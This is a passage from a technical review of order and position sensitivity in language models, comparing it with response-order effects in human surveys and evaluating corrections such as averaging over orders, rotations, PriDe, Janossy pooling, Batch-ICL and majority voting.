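Ruscio and colleagues studied how a model with rotary encoding can respond to absolute position when the encoding depends only on the distance between tokens. One route is the causal mask. If all scores are equal, the second token gives each visible token a weight of 1/2 and the hundredth gives each a weight of 1/100, so the weights depend on the token's position. The other route is the residual stream, which carries position information from earlier layers. Among the first five tokens, they attributed 80 percent of the effect to the mask in Qwen, 62 percent in Llama and 49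 percent in Mistral. The effect was small beyond the first 25 tokens, so it can't explain much about how models treat documents deep in a long prompt.

Disabling rotary encoding in these trained models made absolute position two to three times more visible in the attention scores. But removing rotary encoding after training is different from training without it. A fairer test would be to train otherwise identical language models with and without rotary encoding on the same text, then compare their accuracy at each position.

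## Do these effects resemble those of people answering surveys?

Pollsters have long known that people's answers depend on the order of the options, which survey researchers call a response-order effect. A primacy effect favors options near the beginning of the list, and a recency effect favors those near the end. If models showed the same effects for the same reasons, they could stand in for people when researchers test a questionnaire, and theories of why people show these effects might also explain why models do.

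### Order effects in surveys

In the 1984 General Social Survey of American adults, respondents looked at a card listing 13 qualities and picked the three most desirable for a child to have. About two thirds saw the list in its usual order, and the rest saw it in reverse.

| Quality | Usual order: place / chosen by | Reversed order: place / chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st / 26.4% | 13th / 10.1% |
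| Honest | 3rd / 65.7% | 11th / 48.4% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 5th / 38.6% | 9th / 40.8% |
| Considerate of others | 11th / 24.9% | 3rd / 39.5% |
| Good student | 13th / 6.5% | 1st / 16.4% |

Reversing the list revealed a primacy effect of up to 17 percentage points and moved good manners from fifth to eleventh in popularity. When respondents then picked the three least important qualities, order made almost no difference, perhaps because they knew the list by then and had fewer qualities left to consider.

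When interviewers read the options aloud, recency is more common. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analyzed 548 two-option experiments from Gallup telephone polls. On average, people chose an option 2.2 percentage points more often when they heard it last than first. The effect was usually too small to detect in a single experiment. Significant recency appeared in 19.2 percent of the experiments and significant primacy in 1.8 percent.

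The leading explanation is satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. People tend to look for reasons to choose whichever option they are considering. Someone reading a card may start at the top and stop at the first acceptable option, which produces a primacy effect. Someone on the telephone has little time to think about the first option before the interviewer reads the second, so the last option gets the most thought, which produces a recency effect.

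Satisficing should be more common when a question is hard or a respondent has less skill or motivation. Holbrook and colleagues found average effects of 2.9 points among people who hadn't finished high school, 2.6 among high school graduates and 0.6 among people with at least some college. They also rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 1, based on the number of sentences and the length of sentences and words. A 0.1 increase in difficulty was associated with an effect 2.8 points larger in the least educated group but only 0.1 points larger in the most educated. Effects were 1.9 points larger when the options were full sentences than when they were single words. The experiments randomized order but not wording, so other differences between the questions could explain part of these results.

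The contrast between readers and listeners holds for unordered options, but on rating scales people favor the points near the beginning whether they read or hear them, according to *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (2025). *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) described the human findings as often apparently inconsistent, so there is no single human pattern for a model to match.

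### Memory for lists

Psychologists also use "primacy" and "recency" to describe how people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Forgetting can't explain the primacy effect in the child-qualities experiment, because the card stayed in view. Forgetting may contribute to recency effects in telephone surveys, where the last option is freshest in memory.

The U-shaped curve of accuracy by document position in a prompt looks more like this memory pattern than like a response-order effect, which usually favors one end. But similar curves don't show that models and people share a mechanism. A transformer can still attend to the middle documents when it answers, whereas a person who has forgotten a word can't look at it again.

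### Direction and size

Comparisons between people and models have to use the same measure. A survey respondent normally answers a question once, in one order, so surveys compare the share choosing an option in two groups given different orders. Changes in opposite directions cancel, as they do in a position spread. A human effect of 2 points is not comparable with the mean flip rates of 13 to 62 percent in the 2026 audit of multimodal models, because many more than 2 percent of people might change their answers if they heard the options in another order.

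Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, used a measure closer to that of a survey. They reversed the order of the options in 271 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and sampled 50 answers to each version from each of nine models. As a control, they left the options unchanged and scrambled the inner letters of words in the question ("pvarite citziens"). The table shows the average changes in percentage points, with statistically insignificant changes in parentheses.

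| Model | Options reversed | Letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.9 | (−0.3) |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1 | (3.2) |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −9.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | −9.3 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | (−0.5) | 15.0 |
| Solar (tuned Llama 2 70B) | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | (−2.7) | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | 11.9 |

Tjuatja and colleagues interpret positive values in the first column as primacy, the pattern they expect from people who fill in written questionnaires. The formula printed in the paper, taken literally, would make positive values indicate recency instead. Under either reading, four models have a significant effect in one direction, three have one in the other direction, and two have no significant effect.

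Later results with rating scales mostly show recency. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They ran every version of each question 25 times. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often, though a ratio of about 20 could mean a rise from 1 to 20 percent or from 4 to 80 percent.

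Rupprecht and colleagues compare this result to the recency effect, in which people who hear the options tend to choose the later ones. The comparison is doubtful because people favor the beginning of ordered scales even when they hear the options. Reversing the scale also changed the number beside each answer, so if "very important" moves from 1 to 5, a model might choose it more often because it prefers the number 5 rather than the last position.

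In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a model imitated members of different demographic groups. Reversing the scale shifted its average answers, again toward later options. The shift was in the same direction for every group, so it probably came from the underlying model rather than the people it imitated.

Some of the models' biases have no obvious human counterpart. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* and found a strong preference for the option labeled A. The preference persisted when they randomized the A option's position in the list, unlike the primacy effect in people, which depends on an option's position.

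Average effects can be small in newer models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a primacy effect of 2.1 points across recent models, about as large as the telephone effect but in the opposite direction. For 82.7 percent of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 runs, 12 of which used the flipped order. But in follow-up questions, gpt-5-mini favored the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer in its own words, and the last option by 23.3 points in a yes/no format and 12.9 points in a forced choice. All three formats were text, so the difference between reading and hearing can't explain the change of direction.

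Fewer studies compare people and models directly on the same material. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), both read about a man and a woman, and the order in which the two appeared varied. Order had no detectable effect on people or Claude but a significant effect on GPT-4o, so whether a model reacts to order as people do can depend on the model.

### Difficulty and uncertainty

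The closest similarity is that order matters more when the answer is uncertain. Order effects are larger for people on hard questions and for models on hard exam questions and close comparisons. More capable models also change their answers less often when the order changes, much as educated respondents show smaller effects.

For opinion questions, the similarity is weaker. Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answers, which is zero when it always picks the same option. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the order effect ranged from −0.66 to 0.47 across nine models and was negative for five of them. Part of the reason may be that a model can have low entropy without having a firm opinion. A model that always outputs A has zero entropy, but its answer changes whenever a different option is labeled A.

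Rupprecht and colleagues found that most models were less stable on longer scales. People also tend to show more primacy with long lists, but the study's measure makes the model result hard to interpret. The researchers counted a question as fully stable only if 25 runs of the changed version gave exactly the same distribution of answers as 25 runs of the original. Even a model unaffected by order that chose between two options with equal probability would pass only 11 percent of the time, and more options make an exact match less likely. The study varied the number of options but not their length, so it can't show whether full-sentence options increase the effect in models as they do in people.

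### Typos and rewording

A person who reads "pvarite citziens" usually understands it and gives the same answer. In Tjuatja and colleagues' experiment, scrambling letters significantly changed the answers of seven of the nine models. For the three Llama 2 chat models and the two GPT-3.5 models, scrambling had a larger average effect than reversing the options. A model whose answers shift after a reversal therefore may not be showing a humanlike response to order, because it may react to almost any change in the prompt. The claim about people comes from earlier research on reading, since nobody gave people the scrambled questions.

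Rupprecht and colleagues also found that harmless changes affected the models' answers. Replacing random letters made answers less stable than swapping two letters within a word did. Paraphrasing a question while also reversing its options had the largest effect on eight of the nine models.

### Does satisficing explain the models' answers?

Satisficing saves people effort, but a model that answers with a single letter can't save any by choosing the first acceptable option, because it has to process the whole prompt before it answers. In the telephone polls, recency was stronger after many earlier questions, but a model doesn't get tired during an interview if every question is a separate prompt. A model that reasons in writing could stop at the first acceptable option, but researchers would have to check which options its reasoning considers.

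Training can also change the effect while the architecture stays the same. In the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the effect was large and positive before chat training and negative afterward. Order effects in models may also have causes that don't apply to people, such as the causal mask and preferences for particular label tokens.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that models use order to express indifference. A model with no strong preference between two outcomes might pick A in both orders, whichever outcome had that label. Averaging the two answers turns this into a 50–50 preference, and statistical models built from the averages predicted further choices better. Order effects also became rarer in larger models, which had clearer preferences. These results fit the idea that order matters mainly when preferences are weak. But an ordinary bias toward A would produce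 the same pattern whenever the evidence for both options was about equal, so the results don't show that picking A is a learned way to express indifference.

### Models as simulated respondents

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents, who are expensive to recruit. Order effects can then be mistaken for opinions. Suppose a model gives the label A, which marks the first option, a probability of 0.8 on every yes/no question. The probability of "yes" is then 80 percent when "yes" comes first and 20 percent when "no" comes first. Averaging the two orders removes the bias, but the resulting 50 percent contains no information about what people think.

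Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey. After they averaged over option orders, models without instruction training gave nearly equal probability to every answer, even when the question was whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Instruction-trained models' answers varied more between questions but were usually no closer to the survey results. GPT-4 was the closest match, but its answers were nearer to the survey results than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

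A model that gives every answer equal probability can also seem to represent a particular group, because it will resemble whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were the closest to an even split in the surveys used. They tested models only up to GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current models' answers may carry more information about the population.

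A model can match average opinion without reacting to changes in a questionnaire as people do. Tjuatja and colleagues found that the two GPT-3.5 models matched American opinion about equally well but reacted differently to changes in the questions. A researcher who used such a model to predict how a new option order would shift people's answers could get the direction of the shift wrong, even if the model's original answers looked realistic.

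The order of the questions can matter as well. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), models and people answered questions about affordable housing near them and farther away. Changing which question came first significantly shifted the estimated effect of distance in all four models, by 0.10 to 0.37. The shift in people was 0.04 and not significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval included shifts as large as those of two of the models, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models were more sensitive than people.

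Some aggregate results are robust to order. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the answer choices changed the main rate calculated from models' survey answers only slightly, from 0.570 to 0.584, though individual answers could still have changed in both directions and offset each other. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that simulated answers also depend on whether researchers read them from first-token probabilities or from generated text, so correcting for order alone may not be enough.

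### What randomizing the order corrects

Holbrook and colleagues recommend that pollsters routinely rotate the order of options, which they say most organizations don't do. If half of the respondents see an option first and half see it last, its expected share is

$$\bar p=\frac{p_{\text{first}}+p_{\text{last}}}{2}.$$

For "good manners", this gives (26.4 + 10.1)/2 = 18.3 percent. Pooling the actual respondents gives 21.0 percent, because twice as many saw it at the top. Neither figure is the share of people who would choose good manners without a list. Rotation only ensures that no option benefits more than another from its place.

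Rotation also doesn't correct individual answers. Suppose 940 of 1,000 people have settled opinions, split evenly between two options, and the other 60 pick whichever option they hear last. With a fixed order, the last option gets 53 percent. With random orders, each option gets about 50 percent, but those 60 answers still depend on the order, and the data don't show which answers they are.

These errors can matter when researchers relate answers to other facts about the respondents. In the 1984 experiment, the correlation between income and valuing conformity over self-direction was −0.27 with the usual order and −0.46 with the order reversed. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that order can affect correlations as well as averages.

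Researchers who simulate surveys now use similar corrections. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) presents each rating scale to the models in both directions, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the scale for half of the sampled answers. These corrections are reasonable for estimating a population average, but a user who asks a model for one decision gets one answer, with the options in one order. Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question again in another order with no memory of its first answer, so a developer can average over orders for each individual question.

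## Can averaging over orders remove the dependence?

A developer who can run a model several times on each question can make the final answer order-independent without changing the model. The software runs the model on every order of the segments, translates each result back into content, and averages the results. This procedure is symmetrization. If $f$ returns one score per option, the averaged scores are

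$$\bar f(x)=\frac1{n!}\sum_{\pi\in S_n}\pi^{-1}f(\pi x),$$

where $f(\pi x)$ contains the scores for the reordered list and $\pi^{-1}$ moves each score back to the option it belongs to. When the output doesn't refer to places in the list, such as the probability of "yes" after reading ten documents, there is nothing to move back and $\pi^{-1}$ drops out.

To see that the result no longer depends on order, suppose the same options arrive as $\sigma x$. The sum then contains the terms $\pi^{-1}f(\pi\sigma x)$. As $\pi$ runs through all permutations, so does $\tau=\pi\sigma$, hitting each one exactly once. Since $\pi^{-1}=\sigma\tau^{-1}$,

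$$\bar f(\sigma x)=\frac1{n!}\sum_{\tau\in S_n}\sigma\tau^{-1}f(\tau x)=\sigma\bar f(x).$$

Each option's averaged score stays the same when the options are reordered, so the same content is chosen in every order unless there is a tie. The proof assumes only that the model gives the same output whenever it gets the same prompt. If the software samples one answer per order instead of reading the probabilities, noise from random sampling remains.

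### Averages and votes

The table shows made-up probabilities for the question "Which city is the capital of Australia?" The model gives the correct answer, Canberra, a high probability when Canberra is listed first. Otherwise, it gives Sydney a somewhat higher probability than Canberra.

| Order of the options | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Canberra |
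| Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Canberra |
| Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Sydney |
| Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Sydney |
| Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | Sydney |
| Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Sydney |
| Average | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.063 | Canberra |

Averaging the probabilities selects Canberra, but a majority vote selects Sydney by four to two. Both rules are order-independent, but they differ because an average gives more influence to orders in which the model is confident, while a vote counts every order equally. Weighting by confidence helps in this example, but it would hurt if the model were confidently wrong in two orders and narrowly right in four. Voting is often the only choice when a company's interface returns text without probabilities. It also produces ties more easily,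 which can bring back the dependence on order.

### What averaging guarantees about log loss

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer. Write $q_g(y)$ for the probability of the correct answer $y$ under order $g$, and $\bar q(y)$ for its average over orders. Adding and subtracting $\log\bar q(y)$ splits the expected loss of one random order into two parts:

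$$\mathbb E_g\big[-\log q_g(y)\big]=-\log\bar q(y)+J,\qquad J=\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb E_g\big[\log q_g(y)\big].$$

The logarithm is concave, meaning a straight line between two points on its curve never rises above the curve. The average of several logarithms is therefore at most the logarithm of their average, so $J$ can't be negative. $J$ is zero only if every order gives the correct answer the same probability.

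For Canberra, the average loss over the six orders is 0.672. The loss of the averaged prediction is $-\ln 0.555=0.589$, so $J=0.083$. Averaging guarantees a loss no higher than the average over orders, but the loss can still be higher than that of the best order, which is 0.105 here.

Chlon and colleagues prove this decomposition for the extra loss relative to a Bayesian predictor. Their version requires the Bayesian prediction to be the same in every order, so it covers only orders that preserve the task.

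A lower log loss doesn't imply higher accuracy. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.55 in four orders and 0.10 in two, and one other option has the rest. A randomly chosen order gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. Averaging over all six orders gives the correct option a probability of 0.40, so the averaged prediction is always wrong, even though the expected log loss falls from 1.17 to 0.92.

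Chlon and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU predictions over 16 orders of the worked examples. The loss fell from 0.7235 to 0.7212, a tiny but statistically clear improvement. Accuracy rose from 69.9 to 70.1 percent, which could be chance. They also turned GSM8K's math problems into multiple-choice questions and varied the number of orders.

| Orders averaged | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
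| 1 | 1.542 | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.516 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 1.502 | 43.0% |
| 8 | 1.495 | 42.9% |

When predictions don't vary too widely, the extra loss that remains after averaging over $k$ random orders shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. Two orders should then capture half of the possible gain, and eight orders should capture seven eighths. In the table, two orders give a gain of 0.026, which would imply 0.046 for eight, close to the measured 0.048. A developer who wants better probabilities can therefore get most of the benefit from a handful of orders.

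How much averaging helps depends on the model. On questions with retrieved evidence, it reduced the loss for Qwen2.5-7B by 0.104 nats per token, which raises the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens by 11 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the loss by only 0.010 nats per token, which raises that probability by 1 percent.

### Rotations instead of all orders

Averaging over every order of $n$ items removes the dependence exactly, but it takes $n!$ runs. A model judge that compares two answers needs only two runs, while a prompt with ten documents needs 3,628,800.

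Zheng and colleagues reduce the number of runs to $n$ by using only the rotations of a list. For four options these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, where each letter stands for an option's content. Each option appears once in every position and once beside every label, so none gets the favored label more often than another.

The average is the same whichever of these four orders the software starts from, because rotating a rotated list gives another rotation of the original. Swapping two options can change the average. For example, swapping B and C gives ACBD, which has a different set of rotations. The 24 orders of four options fall into six classes of four rotations each, and the average is guaranteed to stay the same only within a class. For $n$ options, there are $(n-1)!$ classes.

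In the Canberra example, one class gives Canberra an average of 0.557 and the other 0.553. The difference is small because that model is mostly sensitive to which option comes first. Averaging over rotations works less well for effects that depend on the options' relative positions. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-4 and InstructGPT, order mattered most when the two most plausible options were first and last. If those options are A and B, they are first and last in one of the four rotations of ABCD but in none of the rotations of ACBD.

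### Random samples and sorting

With $K$ orders drawn independently at random, the average of a probability has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across all orders. In the Canberra example, $\sigma$ is 0.24, so 6 random orders leave an error of about 0.10 and 24 leave 0.05. On MMLU, where Qwen2.5-7B's standard deviation was only 0.016 across orders of the examples, 16 orders reduce it to 0.004. The formula doesn't contain $n$, so a list of fifty documents needs no more samples than a list of five if the predictions vary equally.

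If $\sigma$ is unknown, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the full average with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

$$K\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 185 orders for an error of at most 0.10 with 95 percent probability. Close decisions are expensive to settle this way, because halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, study a harder version of the problem, in which one fixed set of weighted orders has to work for every function in a class. They prove that exact invariance requires all $n!$ orders for sufficiently rich classes, but that a number proportional to $\log(n!)/\varepsilon$ is enough to reduce the mean squared difference between orders to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original value. With their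 constant of 8/3 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 400 orders for ten documents. For four options the bound is 85, which is more than the 24 orders that exist. The logarithm comes from requiring the same orders to work for the whole class. A single function needs fewer, since averaging over $K$ random orders divides its mean squared difference by $K$ on average.

If software shuffles the options uniformly at random before each run, the probability of each final answer does not depend on their original order, even with a single run. Nobody can then steer the result by arranging the list, but a user who asks twice may get two different answers.

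Sorting the segments, for instance alphabetically, also removes this randomness. Every listing of the same set then becomes the same prompt, so a single run gives exact invariance. This is consistent with the lower bound, which covers only weights chosen without looking at the input. But sorting doesn't treat the options equally. In the Canberra example, alphabetical order gives the right answer with probability 0.88, while reverse alphabetical order gives the wrong one. *Janossy Pooling* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which sorting a network's nodes by importance led to lower accuracy than a random order.

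### Dividing out the label bias

Zheng and colleagues also developed PriDe, a method that needs little more than one run per question. It assumes that a model's probability for a label is the product of two independent factors, a fixed preference for the label and a belief about the content beside it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(i)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prior}}(i)\cdot P_{\text{belief}}(\text{content at } i).$$

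The belief in each content is assumed to be the same in every order. Taking logarithms turns the product of belief and preference into a sum. Over a full set of rotations, each content appears beside each label exactly once, so the beliefs add the same total to every label. The labels' totals therefore differ only because of preference, and the preference for a label is proportional to the geometric mean of its observed probabilities.

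Suppose a model gives A and B probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 on a two-option question, and 0.60 and 0.40 after the contents of the two options are swapped. The odds in favor of A are 4 and 1.5, and their geometric mean, $\sqrt{4\cdot1.5}\approx2.45$, is the estimated preference for A. On a new question, the model gives A 0.65 and B 0.35, or odds of 1.86 in favor of A. Dividing by 2.45 gives corrected odds of 0.76, so the corrected answer is B, with a probability of 0.57.

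PriDe estimates the preference on a small share of the questions, averages it and applies it to the rest. It doesn't need the correct answers. With four options and an estimation share of 5 percent, it takes $0.05\cdot4+0.95=1.15$ runs per question. Across 20 models, it reduced the bias more than rotations or full averaging did when all three were limited to the same small number of runs. Estimates from 2 percent and 20 percent of the questions were similar. Preferences estimated in one subject area also worked in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the areas were very different.

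The method mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's second-ranked option. Averaging over rotations also changed some confident answers and made the probabilities more even. With either method, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

PriDe doesn't guarantee invariance, because it assumes that order affects answers only through a constant preference. In the earlier example, a model always picks the first option on one question and the second on another. These preferences cancel in the average, so PriDe makes no correction and both answers still change when the options are swapped. PriDe works well against the strong label biases that Zheng and colleagues measured, but poorly against order sensitivity that varies from question to question.

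### Averaging inside the network

The methods so far combine a model's final outputs. Janossy pooling puts the average inside a network, as a layer:

$$\rho\Big(\frac1{n!}\sum_{\pi\in S_n}f(\pi h)\Big),$$

where $h$ is a list of vectors, $f$ is a network that is sensitive to order, and $\rho$ is another network that processes the average. The result is invariant for the same reason as before, and training can adjust both networks to work with it.

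Murphy and colleagues shorten the sum by letting $f$ read only the first $k$ items of each reordered list. The sum then has $n!/(n-k)!$ different terms, or 90 for ten items and $k=2$. The result is still exactly invariant, but the layer itself can represent only interactions among up to $k$ items. In one test, networks had to compute the difference between the largest and smallest of five integers, and $\rho$ was a linear layer. Accuracy was 4 percent with $k=1$, 9 percent with $k=2$ and 21 percent with $k=3$, while a recurrent network that read all five integers reached 98 percent. With a more powerful $\rho$, even $k=1$ reached 97 percent, so a later layer can make up for much of the restriction.

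They trained the recurrent network on one random order per example at each step. This minimizes the average loss over orders instead of the loss of the average output. By the inequality behind $J$, the first is an upper bound on the second when the loss is convex and no further network follows the average. The gap shrinks as the outputs for different orders become more alike, so this training also pushes the network toward order-independence. Some dependence remained after training. When the task was to compute the variance of ten integers, averaging over 20 orders at test time instead of using one lowered the typical error from 1.43 to 1.20. On a protein classification task, extra orders helped at first but added little after about the seventh.

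*Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) averages inside an existing language model without training it. For a prompt with $N$ worked examples, it runs the model $N$ times, each time with one example and the question. At a chosen layer, it averages the attention outputs for the last token and inserts the result into a run that contains only the question. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. Because the runs are short, the method is also faster than a normal prompt. With four examples, a news classification test took 513 seconds instead of 697.

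The table shows the accuracy of two Llama 2 models with four examples.

| Task | 7B: normal / Batch-ICL | 13B: normal / Batch-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 54.9 / 58.7 | 63.8 / 69.7 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 53.0 / 65.2 | 78.1 / 79.2 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 50.7 / 52.4 | 51.1 / 56.7 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 28.7 / 29.3 | 30.5 / 31.4 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 40.5 / 66.9 | 52.4 / 56.5 |

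Accuracy rose in every case, but many of the scores from normal prompts are close to chance, which is 50 percent for SST-2 and 25 percent for the four news topics. The largest gain, on MRPC, is the least convincing because about two thirds of the pairs in that dataset are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" would do as well as the 7B model with Batch-ICL. Newer models of similar size classify movie reviews with over 90 percent accuracy from normal prompts, and we can't tell from these results whether the method would help them.

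On SST-2 with four examples, Batch-ICL beat 65 percent of the 24 orders with the 7B model and 71 percent with the 13B model, so a well-chosen order can still do better. The method also needs about 300 labeled questions to choose which layer to average in, because averaging in an early layer doesn't work. And since no run contains more than one example, the model can't compare examples, which it might need to do to infer a rule. DEmO has the same limitation. According to Saglam and Kalogerias, it adds up how each example alone shifts the label probabilities, and so requires a fixed set of labels.

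Zhang and colleagues repeat the averaging over several layers to try to restore some interaction between the examples, so that each one acts on a state the others have already influenced. With four examples, this raised the 7B model's SST-2 accuracy from 58.8 to 62.1 percent. For this comparison, they picked the best layer for each test question in hindsight, so it overstates what a user would get.

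### Votes and abstentions in the 2026 audit

Paruchuri and colleagues compared several ways of using multiple orders in 26 combinations of model, dataset and type of segment, with Gemini models.

| Policy | Runs per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 62.9% |
| Two orders, answer only if they agree | 2 | 64.8% of answered questions |
| Majority of three orders | 3 | 64.8% |
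| Majority of six orders | 6 | 64.0% |
| Worst order, chosen with the answer key | 6 | 58.0% |
| Best order, chosen with the answer key | 6 | 67.4% |

The policy with two orders answered 79.7 percent of the questions and abstained on the rest. Its accuracy is about 59 percent if abstentions count as errors, so it is an improvement only if a person or a better model can answer the questions it skips. (Multiplying average accuracy by average coverage gives 52 percent, but the two figures can differ if coverage is higher on easier tests.) On the text tasks where the measure was meaningful, comparing two orders detected 47 to 80 percent of the questions whose answers changed somewhere in six orders, so an answer that is the same in two orders may still change in another.

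A judge comparing two answers is the exception, because there are only two orders to try. Declaring a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree makes the result exactly order-independent, though it can leave many pairs undecided. GPT-4o mini reversed 38 percent of its verdicts on JudgeBench when the answers were swapped, so all of those pairs would count as ties.

Six votes did not beat three. Voting makes the model's more common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model is right in 70 percent of orders. A majority of three random orders is then right 78 percent of the time. If the model is right in only 30 percent of orders, the same vote is right 22 percent of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the gains and losses cancel, and more votes increase both equally. An even number of votes also allows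 ties. With two possible answers and ties settled at random, six votes are exactly as accurate as five. The remaining difference of 0.8 points between three and six votes could be chance.

Voting over different orders can work better or worse than voting over repeated runs in one order, depending on the segments. Repeated runs in the original order did better for answer options, while six different orders did as well or better for passages of evidence, by up to 9 points.

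Even choosing the best order with the answer key would have raised accuracy by only about 4.5 points and left a third of the questions wrong. Most of these errors have some cause other than order, so combining orders is unlikely to fix them. For example, if a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a higher probability than Canberra in every order, neither adding up the probabilities nor taking a vote will select Canberra.

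Averaging can correct an error that occurs in every order only if different wrong answers rank first in different orders. Suppose the correct answer, Canberra, always has a probability of 0.45, while Sydney has 0.50 in half of the orders and 0.05 in the other half, and Melbourne has the reverse. Canberra never ranks first, so a majority vote over the orders would not choose it, but its average of 0.45 is higher than the average of 0.275 for each of the others.

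On MMLU, combining orders in a better way than averaging seems to offer little gain. Chlon and colleagues tested 1,200 questions and found only 40 that the model answered correctly in at least one order but got wrong when they averaged over 16 orders. Always choosing the best order would therefore have added 3.3 percentage points.

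## Do prompting, longer reasoning or training remove the dependence?

Averaging over input orders requires extra runs and leaves the model unchanged. Those runs would be unnecessary if the model gave the same answer in every order, either because it reasons before answering or because it learned to in training.

### Step-by-step prompts and thinking modes

Li and colleagues repeated their test of moving the correct MMLU answer from A to D, this time with "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. Without worked examples, the average position spread of the eight models fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points. With five worked examples, adding written reasoning to the examples reduced the spread from 14.5 to 2.9 points, mostly because Qwen3-1.7B went from 56.9 to 5.5. GPT-5.2's spread, however, stayed at 3.6 points without examples and rose from 2.2 to 8.1 with them. Step-by-step prompts also worked less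 reliably outside English, since the large spreads described earlier for other languages occurred with these prompts.

Li and colleagues call thinking models, also known as reasoning models, nearly immune to position bias, but their evidence is narrow for such a general claim. They tested thinking mode only on two models from one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking made V3.2's results more even across positions, for both answer options and documents. On English answer options, V4 had a spread of only 1.5 points without thinking, so there was little bias to remove, and thinking lowered its accuracy.

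### Why thinking models still flip

The closed models in the 2026 audit by Paruchuri and colleagues also reasoned before answering. The Anthropic and Google models had a budget of 8,192 thinking tokens, and the OpenAI models ran at medium reasoning effort. The closed models' mean flip rates were still 13 to 31 percent.

Most of the conflict comes from using two different measures, the difference in accuracy between positions and the flip rate. Suppose order affects the model's answers to 5 of 100 questions. It misses two of them only when the correct option is at A, one only when it is at B, one only at C and one only at D. Accuracy then differs between positions by at most one percentage point, but the flip rate is 5 percent, which is about what reordering the options added beyond decoder noise for the two Gemini models. A model could therefore look nearly unaffected by order on the first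 measure but not on the second.

The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues hid one relevant document among random ones, while the audit included medical evidence and mixtures of text and images, on which even the closed models changed their answers for 24 to 36 percent of items.

Decoder noise explains some of the remaining gap, but probably not most of it. Paruchuri and colleagues also tested the six closed models by running each order three times and taking the majority answer. The flip rates changed by no more than 4 points. Three runs don't remove all the noise, but the rates should have fallen further if noise had caused most of the flips.

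Other tests of reasoning models also found order effects. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reordered the answer options in GPQA Diamond for several reasoning models, and most scores changed by more than 5 percentage points. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw, and they often picked the sound design in only one of the two orders. The order also affected their reasoning, as several models thought longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second.

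Whether reasoning reduces order dependence can depend on the question. Two studies gave Llama 3.1 8B step-by-step prompts and got opposite results. When it judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that held when the answers were swapped rose from 25 to 68 percent. When it made economic choices in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), its estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63. The bias also grew in two other small models and changed direction in a fourth. One possible reason is that an economic choice has no correct answer for the reasoning to converge on, so the model may write a justification for the option it already favored.

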